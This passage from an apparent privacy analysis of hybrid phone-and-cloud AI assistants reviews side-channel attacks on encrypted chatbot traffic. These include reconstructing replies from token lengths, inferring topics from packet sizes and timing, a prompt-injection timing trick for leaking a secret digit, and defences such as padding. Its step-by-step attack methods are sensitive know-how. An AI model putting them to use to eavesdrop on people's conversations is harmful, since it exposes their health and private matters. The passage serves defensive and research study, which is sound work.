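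A rough calculation shows what these AUCs would mean in an office. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 employees often ask medical questions, and that the attacker's scores for both groups follow bell curves of the same width. If the attacker is a manager who sets the threshold so that 10 percent of the other employees are wrongly flagged, an AUC of 0.707 means flagging about 15 frequent askers and 95 other people. An AUC of 0.92 would raise the number of frequent askers flagged to about 38, with the same 95 others. In both cases, most of the people flagged would be wrongly suspected, and they could be harmed if the manager acted on the suspicion. A real manager would do somewhat worse, because Chen's test left out everyone who asked medical questions only occasionally.

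The 0.707 is also below the 0.83 that Chen's model predicts if only the topic of a message affects routing. After 50 decisions, the model predicts 0.90, but the real figure was 0.74, based on only 63 frequent askers.

A likely reason for the shortfall is that people's routing rates also vary with habits unrelated to health, such as how often they ask for stories or code. Chen measured the variation in routing rates among users with no medical questions as 0.35, on a scale where 0 means they all share one rate and 1 means each user's messages always go to the same model, so these habits have a large influence.

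The WildChat data may also make the attack look weaker than it would be against employees. A network address can cover a whole family or office, and one person can appear under several addresses, whereas a company's log usually has the employee's own name or key. The public version of WildChat leaves out conversations flagged as toxic and some that contained sensitive personal information, so the people who confided the most may be missing. However, Chen's attacker had examples of users whose medical habits he already knew, and an employer would have to find such examples some other way. No one has yet measured how well routing decisions identify people who often write about self-harm, because the self-harm flags come from LMSYS, which doesn't record who wrote each message.

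### What changes when the weak model is on the phone

If a phone used RouteLLM to choose between its own model and the cloud, messages routed to the weak model would stay on the device. Messages about medicine and self-harm would then leave the phone less often than others. This would leak information much as a privacy-driven rule does, even though no one designed RouteLLM to protect privacy. Sexual messages would go to the cloud slightly more often than others of the same length, so a connection to the cloud would hint at a sexual message.

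An employer would also find Chen's attack harder to repeat. Chen's attacker always knew he had exactly 20 decisions, whereas an employer whose gateway receives only the escalated messages can't tell from it how many messages there were in total.

The gap could also be much larger or smaller. If an assistant escalates only after checking the local model's draft, the decision depends on what that model is bad at, as in the split neural networks that Kannan and colleagues tested, and Chen's results are weak evidence about it. The routers are also old. Not Diamond told Chen that notdiamond-0001 had not been actively developed for several years, and Chen did not measure the company's current service.

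The preprint, by a single author, first appeared on 7 October 2026, so there has been little time for criticism. There appears to be no published reply, revision or independent replication yet. Chen wrote to the developers of all three routers five days before the preprint came out. Only Not Diamond had answered by publication, and it offered no factual corrections.

Chen has also planned a test of OpenRouter's Auto Router, a commercial service that picks a model for each request. The test will use invented questions about health, mental health and neutral subjects, worded alike except for the topic. This should help show whether the routers are reacting to a question's subject or its phrasing, which chat logs can't settle because people may phrase medical questions differently from other questions. The cause doesn't matter to an observer, but a developer who wants to close the gap in routing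 needs to know it.

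## Reconstructing encrypted replies from token lengths

An observer can infer from a routing decision that a message was unusual, but not what the assistant replied. If the request went to the cloud, the reply crosses the network, and its encrypted packets can reveal some of the wording. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) worked out the length of each token in a chatbot's reply from the packet sizes, then used a language model to guess the words. They attacked ordinary cloud chatbots, mainly ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, not a hybrid assistant.

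### How packet sizes reveal token lengths

At the time, most chatbots sent each token to the user as soon as the model produced it. Encryption barely changes the length of data, so each packet was as long as its token plus a fixed overhead for headers and other data.

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, can hide this. Version 1.3 lets software pad each message, according to the manual of GnuTLS, an encryption library. But padding is optional, and a developer in *TLS1.3 record padding* (2022), a thread on a Java mailing list, noted that the widely used OpenSSL library adds none by default. Most of the chatbot companies hadn't added any either.

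Cloudflare, which runs open models for other companies, shows the effect on its own service in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. Asked about Portugal, a model began its reply with the tokens "Port" and "ug", which were sent in packets of length 95 and 93. Subtracting the four letters of "Port" or the two of "ug" leaves an overhead of 91. An attacker can find this number by using the service himself, or by assuming that the smallest packet holds a single character. He then subtracts 91 from the length of every packet to get the length of each token.

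Other services, including ChatGPT and Copilot, sent the whole reply so far with each new token. The messages then grew steadily, and the length of token i was the difference between two message sizes:

tᵢ = mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁

The table shows both methods applied to a sentence from Weiss and colleagues' paper, "I need more details about your rash." It assumes an overhead of 91 bytes. The token for a word usually includes the space before it, so "need" has a length of five.

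| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet size, one token per packet | 92 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| Message size, whole reply so far | 92 | 97 | 102 | 110 | 116 | 121 | 126 | 127 |
| Token length | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Subtracting the overhead of 91 from each packet size in the upper row gives the token lengths. In the lower row, the attacker subtracts each message's size from that of the next, such as 97 − 92 = 5. This cancels out the overhead, so the attacker needs to know it only for the first token.

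The user's message doesn't leak this way. The phone or browser sends it all at once when the user presses enter, so an observer learns only its approximate total length.

### From token lengths to sentences

A huge number of sentences can share the same token lengths. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun in one gap and a five-letter noun in the other. Nearly 800,000 pairs of nouns fit, and a whole paragraph has vastly more possibilities. To solve this, they treated reconstruction as translation from token lengths into text.

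The attacker first records the victim's traffic, either on the same Wi-Fi network or from inside an internet provider. He keeps the packets that come from the chatbot's known addresses and use the expected protocol, then looks for the beginning and end of the reply. Each service had its own pattern, which an attacker could learn by sending the service a prompt and decrypting his own traffic. ChatGPT sent a 4,200-byte preamble before each reply, and the message size jumped by 71 bytes at the end. When a message was too big for one packet, the server split it, and the attacker had to add the pieces back together.

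Subtraction then gives the sequence of token lengths. The replies averaged about 13 sentences, too many to translate at once, so the attacker divides the sequence into segments. A token of length one is nearly always a punctuation mark, because even the word "a" normally includes a space in its token. The attacker cuts the sequence at these tokens and joins any piece shorter than ten tokens to the next piece. He cannot tell a comma from a full stop, so some segments end mid-sentence.

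Two language models turn the segments into text. Both are versions of T5, an open Google model that can translate between languages. Weiss and colleagues added a vocabulary entry to each model for every token length. One model translates only the opening segment. The other translates each later segment, using the guess for the previous segment as context. For example, if one segment explained how to apply an itch cream, the next might explain how often to use it. The attacker runs each model several times and keeps the output to which the model assigns the highest probability.

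In the paper's illustration, the attacker guesses that the sentence in the table is "I need some details about your rash." The only error is "some" instead of "more", which has the same length.

Weiss and colleagues trained the models on UltraChat, a public collection of AI-generated conversations. They took the first reply from each of about 570,000 conversations that began with a general question, and set aside 10,000 for testing. The opening model took about two days to train on a workstation graphics card, and the other took ten. They have since published the code and the trained models, so another attacker would not have to repeat this work to target similar replies.

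### Why stock phrases help the attacker

Chatbots tend to reuse the same openings. A reply to a personal question may begin by saying that an AI language model has no personal experience, and a reply to a request for a recipe may begin "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for". An attacker who has seen thousands of such openings can recognise one from its token lengths and concentrate on the few words that change, which often name the subject. Refusals could also reveal the subject, because they often state what the chatbot won't help with.

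Lists are also easy to recognise, because a colon with line breaks, the number 1 and a full stop produce the token lengths 3, 1, 1. Some names, such as Yellowstone National Park, have such unusual sequences of lengths that the models often recovered them exactly.

To see how much the chatbot's style mattered, Weiss and colleagues trained a version of the opening model on ordinary web text instead of chatbot replies. The share of opening segments whose topic the attacker could infer fell from over 50 percent to 5 percent. When they gave GPT-4 the token lengths and asked it to write a matching sentence, the share was 0.07 percent. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from knowing how a particular kind of assistant writes.

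### What "reconstructed" means

The best-known results come from the March 2024 preprint, in which Weiss and colleagues reported accurately reconstructing 29 percent of an assistant's replies and inferring the topic of 55 percent. In the version published that August, the figures are 27 and 53 percent. The small drop may be because they removed test prompts that closely resembled training prompts for that version.

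Both pairs of figures cover only the opening segment of each reply, and they measure similarity of meaning rather than exact wording. Weiss and colleagues used a separate language model to convert the original segment and the guess into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compared the lists using cosine similarity. This score runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for the closest match. They counted a topic as inferred if the score was above 0.5, and a segment as reconstructed if it was above 0.9.

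| Result | Preprint, opening segment | Published version, opening segment | Published version, whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic inferred (score above 0.5) | 55% | 53% | 38% |
| Reconstructed (score above 0.9) | 29% | 27% | 9% |
| Every character correct | 14% | 13% | 1% |

An Ars Technica article wrongly describes the 29 percent as perfect word accuracy, and the researchers' university, Ben-Gurion, reposted it on its website. Fewer than half of those segments matched the original exactly.

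The examples in the paper show how much the scores allow:

| Original | Attacker's guess | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Common symptoms of depression in young adults | Identical | 1.00 |
| Important legal points for couples considering divorce | Potential legal points for someone considering divorce | 0.92 |
| Alcohol can harm liver function | Alcohol can harm sleep patterns | 0.66 |
| Certain foods help with mental focus and productivity | Certain foods help with weight loss and inflammation | 0.53 |
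| Strategies for team leaders | Strategies for film studios | 0.44 |

An eavesdropper learns everything important about the divorce from the reconstruction that scores 0.92. The one that scores 0.53 shows that the reply was about food and health but gets the health concern wrong, and it still counts as inferring the topic.

Weiss and colleagues checked the 0.5 threshold by showing 100 people 50 pairs of sentences, each pairing an original with a guess, and asking whether the guess revealed the original's content or topic "in any way". Most people said yes for pairs that scored above about 0.5. This supports the claim that such guesses invade privacy, but even a guess that revealed only the topic would count. An observer who wants to know whether a reply concerned self-harm or low mood would need a closer match than the threshold requires.

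The whole-reply figures are lower because later sentences are less formulaic. They also depend on how accurately the opening segment is guessed. When that guess scored above 0.6, the reconstruction of the whole reply usually passed the 0.5 threshold.

### Results on real traffic

The headline figures assume that the attacker knows the length of every token, but traffic from real services did not always reveal this. OpenAI's servers sometimes sent several tokens together, particularly during the day. Copilot's first message included web addresses and other data of varying length, which hid the lengths of the first two tokens. OpenAI's API, which developers use to build its models into their own products, sent tokens in pairs. Weiss and colleagues trained new versions of their models to handle each of these problems, then tested them on captured traffic.

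| Service | Topic inferred, tokens sent promptly | Topic inferred, tokens sometimes grouped | Every character correct, tokens sent promptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in a browser | 38% | 36% | 4% |
| OpenAI's marketplace of custom chatbots | 53% | 50% | 10% |
| OpenAI's API | 18% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Microsoft Copilot in a browser | 41% | 30% | 0.5% |

These figures again cover only the opening segment. The models used against Copilot were trained only on GPT-4's replies in UltraChat, so an attacker did not need examples from Copilot. Copilot also ran on GPT-4, which probably made its style easier to predict.

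The preprint lists 16 services. It marks 11 as vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Notion's writing assistant, and three as possibly vulnerable. It does not mark the other two, Google's Bard and GitHub's programming assistant, as vulnerable. Google had renamed Bard as Gemini by the time the Ars Technica article appeared. According to the article, Gemini was an exception because it did not send each token as soon as it was ready. When a service sends many tokens together, the observer sees their combined length and cannot tell where one ends and the next begins.

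OpenAI and Cloudflare added padding in March 2024, and Microsoft promised an update. Weiss and colleagues later wrote that every vendor they contacted had fixed the flaw except Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic, which had not answered messages sent over six weeks.

### Limits of the attack

The attack recovers the assistant's reply, not the user's message, but the reply often reveals what the user asked by repeating the question or answering it in detail. For example, an attacker who reads advice on the symptoms of depression in young adults can make a reasonable guess at the request. The reply may not reveal why the user asked or whether the question was about the user.

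Unusual text is harder to reconstruct. When Weiss and colleagues tested replies on topics missing from the training data, the attack's success rate at inferring topics fell from 53 to 28 percent. Yisroel Mirsky, who leads the research group, told Ars Technica that the attack works very well on common questions about subjects such as history or advice, but poorly on arbitrary content such as the solution to a puzzle. Microsoft said the attack was unlikely to predict details like names. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' own examples, but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other replies and other models.

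Cloudflare also points out that the attacker has no way to check his guess. The language models produce fluent English whether they are right or wrong, and the sentence about alcohol and sleep reads as naturally as the one about alcohol and the liver. The attacker can favor guesses that the model rates as highly probable, but those can still be wrong. A controlling partner might take a plausible but false reconstruction as proof of what he suspects and punish the user for a conversation she never had.

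The attack also needs one token per packet, or at least some way to separate the tokens. Sending tokens in pairs cut the share of topics inferred on OpenAI's API to 18 percent, even after retraining. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 APIs were packing a varying number of tokens into each packet, which made the 2024 attack ineffective against them, but it also describes a newer attack on grouped tokens. Services regularly change the format of their traffic, so the software that Weiss and colleagues released starts from a list of token lengths, and users have to write the code that extracts those lengths from packets. Their *USENIX Security ’24 Artifact Appendix* says that an attacker who targets a different service or subject should also retrain the models.

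### Which replies a routing rule exposes

In a hybrid assistant, the routing rule determines which replies an eavesdropper can try to reconstruct. The earlier safety-driven rule escalates 90 percent of sensitive requests and 20 percent of ordinary ones. Under that rule, 786 of every 1,000 replies stay on the phone, but only two of those answer sensitive requests. The other 18 sensitive replies cross the network, so the rule exposes nearly all of the conversations the user would most want to hide.

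The rule also makes the attacker's guesses more reliable, because the router removes most of the replies that could mislead him. Suppose that "sensitive" here means self-harm, and that his reconstruction mentions self-harm for half of the replies about it and 2 percent of the others. These rates are invented for illustration. If all 1,000 replies came from a cloud chatbot, he would flag 10 of the 20 sensitive replies and about 20 of the 980 others, so about 34 percent of his flags would be correct. In the hybrid assistant he sees only 18 sensitive replies and 196 others. He would flag nine of the sensitive replies and about four of the others, so about 70 percent of his flags would be correct.

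Under the same rule, he was only about 8 percent sure from an escalation alone. A rough reconstruction of the opening sentence may be enough to tell a hard question from a crisis.

Replies to people in crisis may be easier to reconstruct than most if their wording is consistent. For safety, a developer may want them to follow a tested script that begins with words of concern and gives a helpline number. An attacker could collect examples by sending similar messages from his own phone and train his models on the replies. No published study appears to have tested this.

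Routing by difficulty exposes a different set of replies, those to hard questions. Solutions to mathematics problems and long pieces of code are closer to the arbitrary content that Mirsky says the attack handles badly. But a hard medical question may also go to the cloud, and the explanation could be much more predictable.

Under a privacy-driven rule, sensitive replies cross the network only if the router makes a mistake. On PRISM's middle path, an eavesdropper could recover at most the short outline that the cloud model writes without seeing some of the private details. The outline's clipped style might also differ from that of the chatbot replies Weiss and colleagues used to train their models.

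The risk to today's phone assistants depends on how their servers send replies. Anderson and colleagues found that an observer of Google's Private AI Compute could work out the total length of a reply, but the 2024 attack also needs the length of each token. A developer can hide these token lengths by sending the reply in larger pieces.

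## Inferring the topic from packet sizes and timing

An observer can infer the topic of an encrypted conversation without knowing the length of each token, so sending replies in larger pieces to hide those lengths doesn't rule out this attack. The observer can record many encrypted replies on one subject, train a classifier on the packet sizes and the gaps between packets, and look for the same pattern in someone else's traffic. This reveals how closely the traffic matches the subject, but none of the wording.

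### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested this approach on 28 cloud models. Their sensitive subject was the legality of money laundering, and they had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" For ordinary traffic, they took 11,716 unrelated questions from the question-and-answer website Quora. They asked each sensitive question 100 times and each ordinary one once, which gave up to 21,716 recordings per model. They varied each request by inserting extra spaces at random, so that the provider could not reuse a stored answer.

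The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages in each reply. The first combined many decision trees, and the second was a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. For the third, a small language model, they sorted the sizes and gaps into 50 ranges and gave them to the model as if they were words. In each of five trials, they held back 20 of the 100 sensitive questions to test whether the classifier could recognise versions it had not been trained on.

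McDonald and Bar Or scored the attack by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The classifier gives each conversation a score, and the attacker flags those above a threshold. Recall is the share of sensitive conversations that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are sensitive. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The AUPRC is the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, while random guessing scores the share of test conversations that are sensitive, about 46 percent here. The AUPRC therefore depends on how common sensitive conversations are in the test data, unlike the AUC.

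With the best classifier for each model, the AUPRC was above 98 percent for 12 of the 28 models and exactly 98.0 percent for another. The paper's text gives 17 models above 98 percent, which doesn't match its table. The lowest AUPRC was 71 percent, for a small Amazon model.

Packet sizes alone usually gave nearly the same score as sizes and timing together, while timing alone never exceeded 85.4 percent. But the attacker did not need the size of each token. The attack scored 99 percent against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, even though they sent an average of 4.4 tokens at a time.

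### Tested and extrapolated precision

In real traffic, far fewer than 46 percent of conversations are about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also estimated the attacker's precision with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every sensitive one. The table gives their results for seven of the models. The AUPRC column comes from tests, and the last three columns are extrapolations.

| Model | Tokens per message (estimate) | AUPRC | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
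|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 97.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

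For 17 of the 28 models, the estimated precision was 100 percent at every recall level up to 20 percent. An attacker would then find up to a fifth of the sensitive conversations and never accuse anyone wrongly. But nobody recorded 10,000 ordinary conversations for each sensitive one. If r is the recall and f is the share of ordinary conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, the estimate is

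precision = r / (r + 10,000 × f)

When the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, f was zero and the formula gave 100 percent precision, however rare the subject. The published figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 ordinary questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among them makes f about 0.04 percent, which means roughly four false alarms for every sensitive conversation when ordinary conversations outnumber sensitive ones 10,000 to 1. At 50 percent recall, precision then falls to 10.5 percent. The table gives this figure for Qwen2.5 Plus and GPT-4.1 nano, so their difference from 100 percent seems to come from a single misclassified question.

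A test of that size cannot establish 100 percent precision. Zero false alarms in 2,340 questions is consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.13 percent. At that rate, an attacker with 20 percent recall would be right about only 1.5 percent of the conversations he flagged. To show that his precision was above 90 percent, the researchers would have needed to test about 1.4 million ordinary conversations without a false alarm. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading these estimates conservatively.

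They also argue that a determined attacker could do better than they did. In a larger experiment on GPT-4o, with 121,111 recordings and about nine ordinary conversations for each sensitive one, every classifier kept improving with more training data. An attacker could also watch several messages in a conversation, or several conversations by the same person, but they did not test this.

### Timing leaks from faster generation

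Some of the timing differences come from methods that providers use to generate text faster. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) examines several, including speculative decoding. In this method, a small "draft" model writes a few tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one step, which takes much less time than writing them one by one. The large model accepts the tokens up to the first one it rejects, and the draft model starts again from there. Predictable text therefore arrives in quick bursts, while difficult text arrives more slowly.

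OpenAI's GPT-4 became easier to attack through timing as OpenAI made it faster. The June 2023 version took as long to answer easy requests, such as counting to 100, as hard ones, such as writing a program. The version released in April 2024 answered the easy requests twice as fast as the hard ones.

Carlini and Nasr first tested open models on their own server, using five such methods. A simulated user held a conversation about either medical symptoms or a programming task, and a classifier guessed the topic from packet timing. By the end of the conversation, the classifier was right between 89.5 and 99.8 percent of the time, depending on the method.

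Carlini and Nasr then automated a browser to put 40 medical and programming questions to ChatGPT's website. Using the packet sizes and timing of a single reply, the classifier identified the right subject 79 percent of the time with GPT-4 and 82 percent with GPT-4o. It also correctly picked the language of a story from ten possibilities about half the time. They used only the first 400 packets of each reply and discarded shorter replies so that the classifier could not rely on reply length.

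Grouping tokens initially protected Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In a test with only two possible requests, the attack was right 60 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. But each token travelled in a wrapper of about 150 bytes, so a packet's size revealed how many tokens it held. After correcting for this, the attacker could tell the two requests apart every time.

An attacker who can add text to the user's request can learn far more than its topic. In one experiment, the request contained a secret number, and the attacker added a question about its first digit, worded so that the draft model always answered no while the large model usually answered correctly. If the true answer was yes, the large model rejected the draft and the second token arrived late. The best wording worked 97 percent of the time on an open model. A network observer normally can't add text to a request,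 but might do so by emailing someone whose assistant reads their inbox.

Both models in these experiments ran on the server. If a hybrid assistant kept the draft model on the phone and used the cloud only to check its output, every check would cross the user's network. An observer could count the checks directly, and would see more of them when the draft model predicted the text less accurately.

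### The length of the reply

An assistant can avoid these patterns by sending the whole reply at once, but the wait still reveals roughly how long the reply is, because language models generate tokens at a fairly steady rate. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, showed that this can be enough to infer something private about a request if the attacker already knows what kind of task the model is doing.

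In one set of experiments, models chose between two answers and explained their choice. Models tend to explain one answer at greater length than the other. For example, Google's Gemma 2 wrote less when it judged two arguments to be similar than when it judged them to be different. Across 12 such tasks, an attacker who knew the reply's token count and the request's length guessed the model's answer correctly 63 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Developers often include a few worked examples in their instructions to the model. When these examples had the same imbalance in length, the attacker's success rate rose by about 15 percentage points.

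On the researchers' own computers, the time a model took was almost perfectly proportional to the number of tokens. For GPT-4o over the internet, the correlation was only 0.37, probably because of OpenAI's optimisations and changing workload. The attacker partly corrected for this by sending his own requests every minute to measure how busy the service was. He then guessed GPT-4o's answer correctly 74.7 percent of the time, though on the imbalanced examples.

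Zhang and colleagues also inferred the language a user was translating into. Languages differ in how many bytes each token covers, so the attacker compared the size of the reply with the time it took. After 50 requests from the same user, the attacker guessed correctly about 76 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker knew the exact number of tokens, accuracy for one of these models was 48 percent after one request and 82.5 percent after 50.

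A phone assistant handles many kinds of task, so the observer usually won't know which one produced a reply. Identifying the topic would be easier if the assistant always answered one kind of message in the same way. For instance, a scripted reply to mentions of self-harm would always have the same size and take about the same time.

### Recovering conversations from deployed services

In *NetEcho*, Zhang and colleagues sorted current language model services into seven types and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. Many other companies build chatbots on these firms' models. Even if the model's owner disguises the traffic it sends to these companies, their software may pass the reply to the user one token at a time, so an observer on the user's network sees undisguised traffic.

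The researchers sent about 10,000 structured medical and legal requests to DeepSeek's services and about 5,000 to the others. A recurrent neural network then predicted the topic of each request, such as the disease the service was diagnosing, from ten options. The table shows how often its top prediction was correct, compared with 10 percent for chance.

| Service | What the packets reveal | Medical | Legal |
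|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | Length of each token | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| Another company's chatbot built on GPT | Length of each token | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek's service for developers | Combined length of one to three tokens | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| OpenAI's service for developers (GPT-4o) | Combined length of about two tokens | 73.0% | 80.7% |

For DeepSeek, the number of tokens in each group was enough by itself to identify the medical topic about 73 percent of the time. For GPT-4o, it was useless because nearly every group had two tokens.

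NetEcho then tries to recover the conversation itself. The attacker begins by sending the service thousands of requests and storing each conversation alongside its traffic. When he records a victim's traffic, he proceeds in four steps:

- A classifier guesses the topic, and the attacker retrieves the stored conversations on that topic with the most similar traffic.
- A language model uses these as examples to write a reply whose token counts and lengths fit the recording.
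- A second model works out what the user might have asked to get that reply.
- The attacker sends this guess to the service and compares the new traffic with the victim's. If it matches better than his earlier examples, he adds it to the collection and repeats the process.

The last step partly solves a problem that Cloudflare had pointed out: an attacker who reconstructs text from token lengths cannot check his guess. But a close match doesn't prove that the guess is right, since different conversations can produce the same traffic.

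NetEcho reports an average success rate of 95 percent and recovery of about 70 percent of the information in each conversation. But it counts a guess as successful if it has at least 50 percent semantic similarity to the original. Weiss and colleagues treated a score of 0.5 as enough only to infer the topic. If the two scales are comparable, many of NetEcho's successes could have important details wrong. The medical requests asked the model to choose a disease from a list, so much of their text was probably easy to predict.

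### Combining the topic with the decision to escalate

In a hybrid assistant, the observer can combine a topic classifier with the routing decision. In an illustrative case, the classifier flags 90 percent of the replies to sensitive requests and 1 percent of the others, one request in 1,000 is sensitive, and every request goes to the cloud. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are sensitive. The classifier flags 90 of those and 999 ordinary requests, so its precision is 90/1,089, or about 8 percent.

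Now suppose the router keeps most ordinary requests on the phone, and one in ten escalated requests is sensitive. Among 1,000 escalated requests, the same classifier flags 90 of the 100 sensitive ones and 9 of the 900 others, so its precision is 90/99, or about 91 percent. As with reconstructed replies, the router has already removed most of the ordinary requests that the classifier might have flagged by mistake.

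An escalation raises the probability that a request is sensitive from one in 1,000 to one in ten only if the router is very selective. The likelihood ratio of an escalation must be 111, so a router that escalates 90 percent of sensitive requests can escalate only about 0.8 percent of ordinary ones. The table compares this router with the two safety-driven rules from the earlier worked example, again assuming that one request in 1,000 is sensitive.

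| Ordinary requests escalated | Likelihood ratio of an escalation | Chance of a sensitive request after an escalation | Chance if the classifier also flags the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (cloud chatbot, which also sends every sensitive request) | 1 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 0.4% | 29% |
| 2% | 45 | 4.3% | 80% |
| 0.8% | 111 | 10% | 91% |

An observer can infer the topic much more accurately by combining the two clues. If 2 percent of ordinary requests are escalated, an observer who relied on the escalation alone would be right less than 5 percent of the time, and one who relied on the classifier alone would be right 8 percent of the time. An observer who used both would be right 80 percent of the time.

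The calculation assumes that the classifier makes mistakes as often on escalated requests as on any others. Whether that holds depends on why ordinary requests escalate. If the router sends hard mathematics and long programs to the cloud, their replies probably look different from a reply to someone in crisis, and the classifier may rarely confuse them. But the safety rule will also escalate some requests by mistake, such as a student's question about suicide in *Hamlet*, and the replies to these may resemble the sensitive ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10 percent of ordinary escalated requests instead of 1 percent, its precision in the last row would fall from 91 to 50 percent.

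A privacy-driven routing rule makes the classifier's flags less reliable. Under the earlier rule, which escalates 5 percent of sensitive requests and 50 percent of ordinary ones, fewer than 1 percent of flagged replies concern a sensitive request.

### From the laboratory to the field

All of these experiments used scripted requests on topics the researchers chose in advance, so the attacks may not work as well on people going about their day. Carlini and Nasr's users asked only about medicine or programming, and the two researchers concede in a footnote that even their more realistic test was not fully open. Whisper Leak comes closer to real use because its ordinary questions covered thousands of subjects. But its sensitive questions were mostly versions of a single question, whether money laundering is illegal, so the replies were probably alike, and the classifier may have learned the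 traffic pattern of one answer instead of a subject. People who write about self-harm say many different things, and none of these experiments included them.

Researchers only partly know how much rewording prompts weakens the attacks. Pouryousef and colleagues identified the model less accurately when they added instructions around each prompt, but they did not repeat this test for the type of request. Their classifier for request types was right about two-thirds of the time on prompts it had never seen. Whisper Leak's results might have been closer to this figure if its sensitive questions had been more varied.

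An attack can lose accuracy when the attacker trains on the wrong kind of traffic. In another test, Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the tasks of AI agents that worked under a central planner, then tested it on agents that communicated directly, and also did the reverse. Accuracy was 83 percent when the training and test agents were organised in the same way, but 52 percent when they were organised differently. The translation attack in *Time Will Tell* was less sensitive to a change of material, as its precision fell only from 82.5 to 79.1 percent when Zhang and colleagues replaced the test sentences with proceedings of the European Parliament.

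Laboratory recordings are also unusually clean. McDonald and Bar Or captured traffic on cloud machines that did little else, and NetEcho computed some of its traffic patterns from the text of the replies. On a home network, other traffic and a weak signal would interfere. Filtering by server address, as Carlini and Nasr did, removes much of the unrelated traffic, but not traffic from the phone's other AI features if the same servers handle them. A poor connection distorts timing more than packet sizes, which favours attacks like Whisper Leak.

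Providers also change their systems, which can make an attacker's training data useless without warning. Carlini and Nasr trained their classifiers once and tested them repeatedly for a month. The attack on Claude kept working, the attack on GPT-4 slowly got worse, and the attack on GPT-3.5 suddenly dropped to chance near the end. The attacker can retrain with modest effort, though. Carlini and Nasr needed 500 requests to learn to tell two prompts apart, and each NetEcho topic classifier took about ten minutes to train on a gaming graphics card. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI changed their services in 2025 after McDonald and Bar Or warned them, so the Whisper Leak results for those services predate the changes.

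The rarity of sensitive conversations is the hardest problem for an attacker who watches many people, and a hybrid assistant eases it if the requests it sends to the cloud are more often sensitive. Suppose field conditions cut the illustrative classifier's recall from 90 to 60 percent and raise its false alarm rate from 1 to 10 percent. If one request in 1,000 is sensitive and all requests go to the cloud, only 0.6 percent of the classifier's flags are correct, and an internet provider would learn almost nothing from them. If the router escalates selectively, so that one in ten requests sent to the cloud is sensitive, 40 percent of the flags are correct. The suspicious partner from the earlier example, who starts at 30 percent, would become 72 percent sure after a flag, even with this weaker classifier and no help from the router.

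## Disguising the reply traffic

A provider can make these attacks harder by changing the size, number or timing of the packets that carry a reply. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues proposed adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in groups, or sending the whole reply at once. A provider can also pad every packet to the same size, insert fake packets, or send packets at a constant rate.

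| Defence | What it hides | What an observer can still see | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Exact length of each token | Number and timing of packets, approximate amount of text | Some extra data |
| Padding to a fixed size | Length of each token or group | Number and timing of packets | A lot of extra data if each packet holds one token |
| Grouping tokens | Individual token lengths and the gaps between them | Combined length and timing of each group | A short delay for each group |
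| Fake packets | Which packets carry text | A blurred version of the original pattern | Two to three times as much data |
| Constant rate | Packet sizes and the model's pace | When the traffic starts and stops | Extra data and some delay |
| Whole reply at once | Token lengths and the model's pace | Total size and the wait before the reply | The user sees nothing until the model finishes |

### How each defence changes the packets

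Cloudflare pads every message in the stream with a string of random length. The table shows an example Cloudflare published. The space before a word counts as part of the token.

| Token | portugal | is | a | southern | European | country | located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters in the token | 8 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Characters of padding | 37 | 10 | 29 | 2 | 8 | 15 | 35 |
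| Total | 45 | 13 | 31 | 11 | 17 | 23 | 43 |

The attacker can no longer infer a token's length from the packet's size, since the message for "southern" is shorter than the one for "a". But the server still sends one message per token, so the attacker can count the tokens and time the gaps between them. Over a long reply, the long and short strings also average out, so the attacker can estimate the total amount of text. Padding every packet to the same size prevents that estimate, but the attacker can still count and time the tokens.

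A server that groups tokens waits until it has several before sending them. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, a group of five takes a tenth of a second to fill, which few readers would notice. A group of 55, about the size that McDonald and Bar Or estimated for Gemini 1.5 Flash, would take more than a second. They suspect that providers group tokens mainly to send fewer messages, and that any privacy benefit is accidental.

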